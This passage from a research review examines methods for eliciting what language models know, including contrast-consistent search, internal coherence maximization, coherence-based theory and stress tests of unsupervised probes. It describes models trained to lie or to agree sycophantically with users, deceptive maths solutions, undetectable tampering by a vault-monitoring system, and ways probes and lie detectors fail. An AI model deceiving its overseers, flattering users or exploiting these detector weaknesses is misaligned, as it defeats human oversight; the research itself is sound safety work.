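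They acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. For example, some of what the network represents might not be expressible in sentences. They offer a separate safety argument that doesn't need a full solution. To cause the kinds of harm they consider, a system would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible systems do that, and that a training process that never rewards consequences wouldn't favour them. A human simulator may be a problem for this argument, because it underestimates exactly the dangers that people can't see, and a single simple rule is enough to coordinate those errors.

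Honesty in their sense also doesn't guarantee truth. An honest system reports the probabilities that its prior and data support. With the numbers from Section 1 and only the footage as evidence, it would honestly report odds of a billion to one in favour of the diamond still being there, even after a theft.

### Experiments

In an early test, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*). They then used probes to look for the right answer inside the models. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts in how well right answers could be separated from wrong ones, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. A method that looks for unusual internal activity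 detected the untruthful cases with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing.

A linear probe is about as simple as a reporter can be, so this is some evidence that honest translation can be simple. But the test favoured honesty because the researchers knew the right answers, and a model that had learned to answer familiar questions wrongly when it saw a name probably still represented the right answers much as it had before. It also didn't have to describe anything in terms foreign to people.

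The experiment by Wen and colleagues (Section 5) is a closer test of which reporter training selects. The labelled examples fitted both "say what is true" and "say what sounds true", and the models kept switching between the two. If simplicity strongly favoured either rule in those models, the models should have settled on it.

Later work has tried to change what the feedback teaches. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a model may ignore scattered errors in its feedback but will learn systematic ones, much as Krestnikov found for errors in text. They therefore describe the evaluator, including its faults, in each training prompt. When people use the model, the prompt instead describes a better evaluator than any in training.

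In one experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. The model wrongly agreed with the user on 47.4% of problems before training, 47.9% after training without descriptions of the evaluator, and 47.6% after training with randomly shuffled descriptions. Training with accurate descriptions lowered this rate to 21.6% and raised the share of correct verdicts from about half to 73.8%. The model learned to use the descriptions in six of nine training runs and kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

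In another experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased articles. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any slanted training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

The reward scheme in the addition experiment made honesty easier to learn than it would be in the vault. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Honesty therefore earned more reward whenever $s$ was below 1, and an accurate description indicated when this was the case. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, agreeing and disagreeing earned the same reward on average, so a model trained without descriptions had no incentive to correct the user. Harris and colleagues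 showed that most of the trained models extended the pattern to a stricter evaluator than any they had trained with, but all nine had been rewarded for contradicting a mistaken user. For tampering that no evaluator can detect, training would contain no example in which the honest answer earns more reward than the one people believe.

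## Can the most coherent set of answers reveal what a model knows?

Human feedback can teach a model to repeat people's mistakes, so some researchers have tried to find out what a model knows without using anybody's answers. Many of them use coherence as a sign of knowledge instead. For example, if a model represents whether the diamond is on its pedestal, it should give opposite answers to "Is the diamond on its pedestal?" and "Is the diamond missing?"

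### A direction that flips under negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that few features inside a language model behave like truth. Adding "not" to a statement flips its truth value but doesn't change its language or topic. If almost nothing else in the model's activations flips this way, a search for something that does should find truth without labels.

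In their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), the researchers first write each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the model on both texts and record its activations. The texts in each pair differ most obviously in their final word, so the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They hope that most of the remaining difference concerns which text is true.

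They then train a probe that turns the activations for a text into a probability $p$ that the text is true. If $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text, the probe's loss on one question is

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \big[\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}\big]^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could meet that condition by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is zero for probabilities of 1 and 0, but also for 0 and 1, so the probe sorts the texts into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues labelled the groups true and false in whichever way gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

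Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, each prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS had apparently found something that the misleading text did not disturb.

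### Any labelling will do

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can get zero loss on every question by giving the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 questions, including the one a person would believe, and each has a probe with zero loss.

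Their second theorem applies to any probe, even an imperfect one. We can reverse the probe's answers to any questions we choose by replacing each of the two probabilities with one minus its value. This leaves the loss unchanged, provided we first correct a small asymmetry in its second term.

The theorems show that something besides consistency must determine which probe training finds, as with Christiano and colleagues' two reporters (Section 8). Here inductive bias seems to favour whatever difference is most prominent in the activations. The theorems don't show that training will find one of these other probes, or even that a simple probe on a given network could represent one.

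Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews and the language model Chinchilla. They ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of CCS at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of its training runs perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic test, they inserted the opinion of an expert named Alice, also chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

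Farquhar and colleagues are cautious about the first Alice experiment, because a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text. They also ran a subtler experiment about classifying topics, using a prompt in which Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Alice gave no opinion on the question being tested, but when the topic was a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given.

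Consistency may not have contributed much even where CCS worked. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most, and doesn't use consistency. It gave similar answers to CCS, so most of CCS's success probably came from writing each question with both answers.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They found that CCS failed to generalise in very basic ways, as did the supervised probes discussed in Section 7, which had trouble with negations. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models do have beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise the point, consistency alone can't guarantee that what we have found is truth.

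Burns answered this kind of objection by arguing that if a model contains only a few truth-like features, we could list them all and then work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency conditions would not exclude them. This is the old objection to coherentism from Section 2, that every coherent system has equally coherent alternatives that contradict it.

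*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later attempted a repair. It noted that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. It therefore sorts the pairs into clusters and subtracts each cluster's own averages, which should also remove differences such as "Banana" versus "Shed". Other researchers tried this in 2026 on prompts containing a professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

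### Labels that predict one another

CCS examines one question at a time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the answers to thousands of questions with each other. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), takes a list of claims and looks for the set of "true" and "false" labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model (one trained only to predict text).

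The score for a labelled set $D$ has two parts:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big) - I(D).$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $P$ is the probability the model gives to that label after reading the other claims and their labels. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

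One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labelling the second and fourth "true" and the others "false" contains no contradiction, and each label is easy to predict from the rest because all four follow from one idea of harmlessness. Labelling only the first and fourth "true" would also avoid contradiction, but it would treat lying as harmless and cheating as harmful, so the labels would be hard to predict from one another.

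Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step.

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. It picks a claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
4. If the total score has risen, it accepts the change. If the score has fallen, it accepts the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the change in score and $T$ is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and gradually falls.

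A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the starting temperature, but a chance below 1% at a temperature of 1. The search can therefore escape from bad early choices and becomes more stable later. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

They then trained the model further on the labels it had produced. These are the accuracies on new claims, with separate tests of CCS where they ran them:

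| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on human labels | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | | 65.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | | | 79.7% |

The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. Its "correct" answers were the majority vote of four people, while each human label used in training came from one person. A method that perfectly predicted people's answers would score very well on this task.

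The other rows are more encouraging. On the misconceptions, a model that repeated popular beliefs should have done badly. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM can't have succeeded by copying their judgment. But the internet contains many corrections of popular myths, and many bloggers mention their own gender, so the pretraining text probably contained the right answers or good evidence for them. It would contain no such evidence about a theft that nobody can detect.

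In one control experiment, Wen and colleagues took a set of correct labels and changed some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models learned much better from ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors fit everything else the model believes about the task, which would make them harder to notice than random errors.

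ICM also works at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A different reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on maths and code.

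ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it. Wen and colleagues imagined a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, and used ICM to label which of two poems is better. The model had no way to know this reader's taste, so the most coherent set of labels reflected something else. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can find only concepts already salient to the pretrained model.

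### Coherence as a probability

Why would labels that predict each other tend to be correct? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory. Take a list of questions in any order and choose one answer to each. If $a_n$ is the answer to question $n$, the coherence of the whole set $\pi$ is

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}\big),$$

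where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability for an answer once it has read the earlier questions and answers. The sum equals the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. This requires the model's probabilities to come out the same in any order, which real language models manage only approximately.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. The other 70% split evenly between four combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise is then the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for either alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of $\log_2 0.3 \approx -1.74$, compared with $\log_2 0.175 \approx -2.51$ for each of the others. Choosing the most popular sauce for each food separately would miss this combination.

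These sets of answers therefore take 1.74 and 2.51 bits to describe in the pretrained model's code, and maximising coherence is the same as minimising description length in that code. This is a simplicity prior, but "simple" here means easy to predict for a network trained on a large part of the internet.

ICM's score is slightly different, because the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose that only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both foods and the other four combinations have 24.75% each. Mayonnaise on both now takes 6.6 bits, against 2.0 for mustard and ketchup, so it is no longer the most coherent choice in Qiu and colleagues' sense. But it still gets a perfect score for mutual predictability, because mayonnaise on either food makes it certain on the other, whereas mustard on a burger leaves two equally likely sauces for the fries. So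 mutual predictability can favour a rare but self-contained system of answers over a common one, which is close to Russell's complaint about the hanged bishop. In practice, the search starts from a few random labels and follows the model's predictions, and it may never get near such a system.

### A guarantee and its condition

Qiu and colleagues connect coherence to accuracy by adding some correct labels. Suppose we know the correct answers to $N$ questions, drawn at random from the full list. The learner chooses the set of answers that does best on these after subtracting a penalty for length, much as in Sterkenburg's version of Occam's razor (Section 3). If the correct answers to the whole list take $L^*$ bits in the model's code, then with probability $1-\delta$ the learner's accuracy on the list is at least

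$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4L^* + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With 10,000 labelled questions and $\delta = 0.01$, the learner is guaranteed about 80% accuracy if the correct answers take 100 bits and 37% if they take 1,000. At 2,500 bits there is no guarantee. The guarantee therefore depends on how probable the correct answers are under the prior.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the correct answers come from some probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It gives a lower bound on accuracy in bad cases, and the bound is highest for the prior with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\mathcal{D}$. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode answers from $\mathcal{D}$ in a code designed for the prior. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation to $\mathcal{D}$ that anyone can obtain, because it has learned from the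 largest sample.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this result applies only when $\delta$ is so small that $\log_2(1/\delta)$ far exceeds the length of the answers. For answers of 100 bits, that means outcomes much rarer than one in $2^{100}$. A method with the best guaranteed minimum can still do worse than others in ordinary cases, and they have not compared their method with other ways of penalising complexity. The theorem also assumes some labelled examples, while ICM uses none. They conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that the pretrained model already contains the effect of its training examples, so that maximising coherence alone has a similar result.

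In their small experiments, they used a model with a billion parameters to answer 100 school maths problems, then repeatedly replaced some of its answers with new ones written in light of the rest. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but choosing that round requires knowing the correct answers. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, highly coherent set that was often wrong, so the researchers mixed in answers that the model gave without seeing the later ones.

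### If the prior describes what people say

The theorem requires a prior that is close to the process that produces correct answers. Pretraining fits a model to the process that produces text, and the two processes differ wherever people are systematically wrong.

Suppose a model that has learned how people describe videos is asked twenty questions about a staged video of the vault, such as whether the diamond is there, whether anyone has been in, and whether the camera works. For illustration, say it gives a probability of 99% to the set of answers people would give and 1% to the true set. The first set takes 0.01 bits to encode and the second 6.6, so the most coherent answers are those of a human simulator. The unmodified model would give the true answers one time in a hundred, but after maximising coherence it would never give them.

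More generally, maximising coherence amplifies whatever the prior already favours. This helps if the truth is the most probable single set of answers, even when errors are common. Krestnikov's models in Section 5 had this advantage when errors were scattered, but lost it when the errors followed one consistent rule, as errors do when everybody makes the same mistake for the same reason.

Correct labels could fix this in principle, since enough labelled thefts would outweigh the 6.6 bits. But the guarantee holds only if the labelled questions are a random sample of all the questions, and people can label only the thefts they can detect.

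Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method might settle on a coherent but false system of beliefs, like a conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretraining data already make most such systems improbable, and that new observations have usually exposed false ideologies. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. The reply seems fair for conspiracy theories, since so much text contradicts them, but it is less convincing for isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues could change a model's belief about a golfer's decision without disturbing anything else, and no observation would reveal a perfectly hidden theft.

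One experiment suggests that coherence can expose falsehoods that a judge would otherwise miss. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 solve small groups of related maths problems, either honestly or with instructions to be wrong but convincing. A very weak model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. But when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict each other, the honest ones scored higher. The researchers infer that answers to many related questions are truthful if they are plausible together. That goes too far, because a single false rule applied everywhere would also make the solutions predict each other. The deceptive solutions probably contained unrelated mistakes, which are easier to detect with this measure.

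In another experiment, they compared kinds of prior by checking whether texts from better models were more coherent under each. As the priors grew, the match between coherence and model quality improved most for priors trained only to predict text, and least for those that had also learned from human preferences. This fits the theory, though they measured model quality by ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the responses they prefer.

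### Stress tests

These methods did well on tests where about half the claims were true, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature of the claims was more prominent than their truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, a method related to ICM that takes less compute and repeatedly puts the model's own labels back into the prompt as examples. They also tested a probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger.

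Canavan and colleagues first added distractions to pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had reached the same answer as one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. They think mentioning the professor reduces accuracy more because the model represents agreement with a person more prominently than it represents punctuation.

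They then tested the methods on real political statements, each labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method tracked political leaning when that was the target, and nearly every method still did when the target was factual accuracy. The results were similar for online comments, where methods meant to find sexually explicit comments mostly tracked toxicity instead, or tracked both about equally.

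A third kind of test changed the balance of the training data. If every maths solution in the training set is correct, "Yes" is always the true answer, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation should remove information about truth as well as about the word. CCS and PCA got significantly worse in this case. When every solution was wrong, they did as well as before or better, although by the same reasoning they should have failed, and nobody seems to know why.

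Unbalanced data matter for safety because the events people most want to catch are rare. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on such data, using sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the scores when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe.

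| Method | Asked for factual accuracy, mainly follows | Asked for explicitness, follows toxicity at least about as much? | Detecting malicious commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | political leaning | no | at most 0.75 |
| CCS | political leaning | yes | at most 0.75 |
| PCA | political leaning | yes | at most 0.75 |
| Probe trained on easy labelled task | political leaning | yes | 0.87 (larger model), 0.67 (smaller) |
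| Combination of many PCA probes | factual accuracy | yes | at most 0.75 |

The probe trained on number comparisons did best at detecting malicious commands because it wasn't trained on the unbalanced data. But its success depended on the model. On the smaller model, it scored 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths claims with opinions on political questions that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% means that the method is equally confident about both. Some methods separated right from wrong maths well, scoring above 0.8 on that task, but the maths never accounted for more than 60% of the variation.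 The methods' confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a question had an objectively correct answer.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They trained a single probe on CCS's loss and the easy labelled task together, hoping the labels would exclude features unrelated to truth. They also combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting each probe either by how well it did on the easy task or by consensus, which meant reversing any probe that disagreed with the majority so far. Combinations of PCA probes were the only method that followed factual accuracy over political leaning, but neither remedy worked reliably across the tests.

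Some of the datasets are artificial, and Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself or any method that trains the whole model on its own labels. ICM may well be more robust than bootstrapping. But people most need such methods when they have no correct answers to check against, and a failure could then go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

### Agreement within a single model

These failures resemble how agreement among witnesses can be worthless as evidence. Agreement is evidence only if each witness has some credibility and the truth is the only thing connecting their reports (Section 2).

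The poems about the sun do not meet the first condition. The model's judgments contained no information about what the imaginary reader liked, so agreement among them could not help. The political opinions are a more extreme case, because there was no fact for the judgments to capture.

The professor and the political statements violate the second. A model may well have some idea of which statements are accurate, but its labels can also agree because they all follow the professor or all follow a party line. Mutual predictability rewards both kinds of agreement. It would even give a higher score to a witness who copies others than to an independent one, because the copier's report is easier to predict.

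Combining probes by majority vote has the same weakness. Even hundreds of probes all read the activations of one network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. Weighting the probes by their results on an easy task is better because it checks their credibility against something outside the model, but only for questions whose answers people already know.

ICM's good results are consistent with this. On maths and common misconceptions, the pretrained model's separate judgments were probably informative, and truth was the most prominent thing connecting them. Coherence could then amplify the evidence from each judgment, as C. I. Lewis thought. But when a vault is run by a system that searches for convincing videos, the most likely common cause of the answers is the video.

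The consistency checks that Christiano and colleagues proposed are more demanding because they look for suspicious correlations in a reporter's answers across many cases. Neither CCS nor ICM includes such checks, and Canavan and colleagues note that they did not test more sophisticated consistency conditions.

They also did not test models that might deliberately interfere with attempts to read them. *Did you lie*, an evaluation of lie detectors, tests a related case, in which a model believes one thing and asserts another. It trained 13 models to lie and checked from their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Most of the lying models that others had built did not meet this standard. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. But every detector that relied on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words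 did much worse on models trained to lie. The misleading prompts in Burns and colleagues' original experiment are the easier kind of test.
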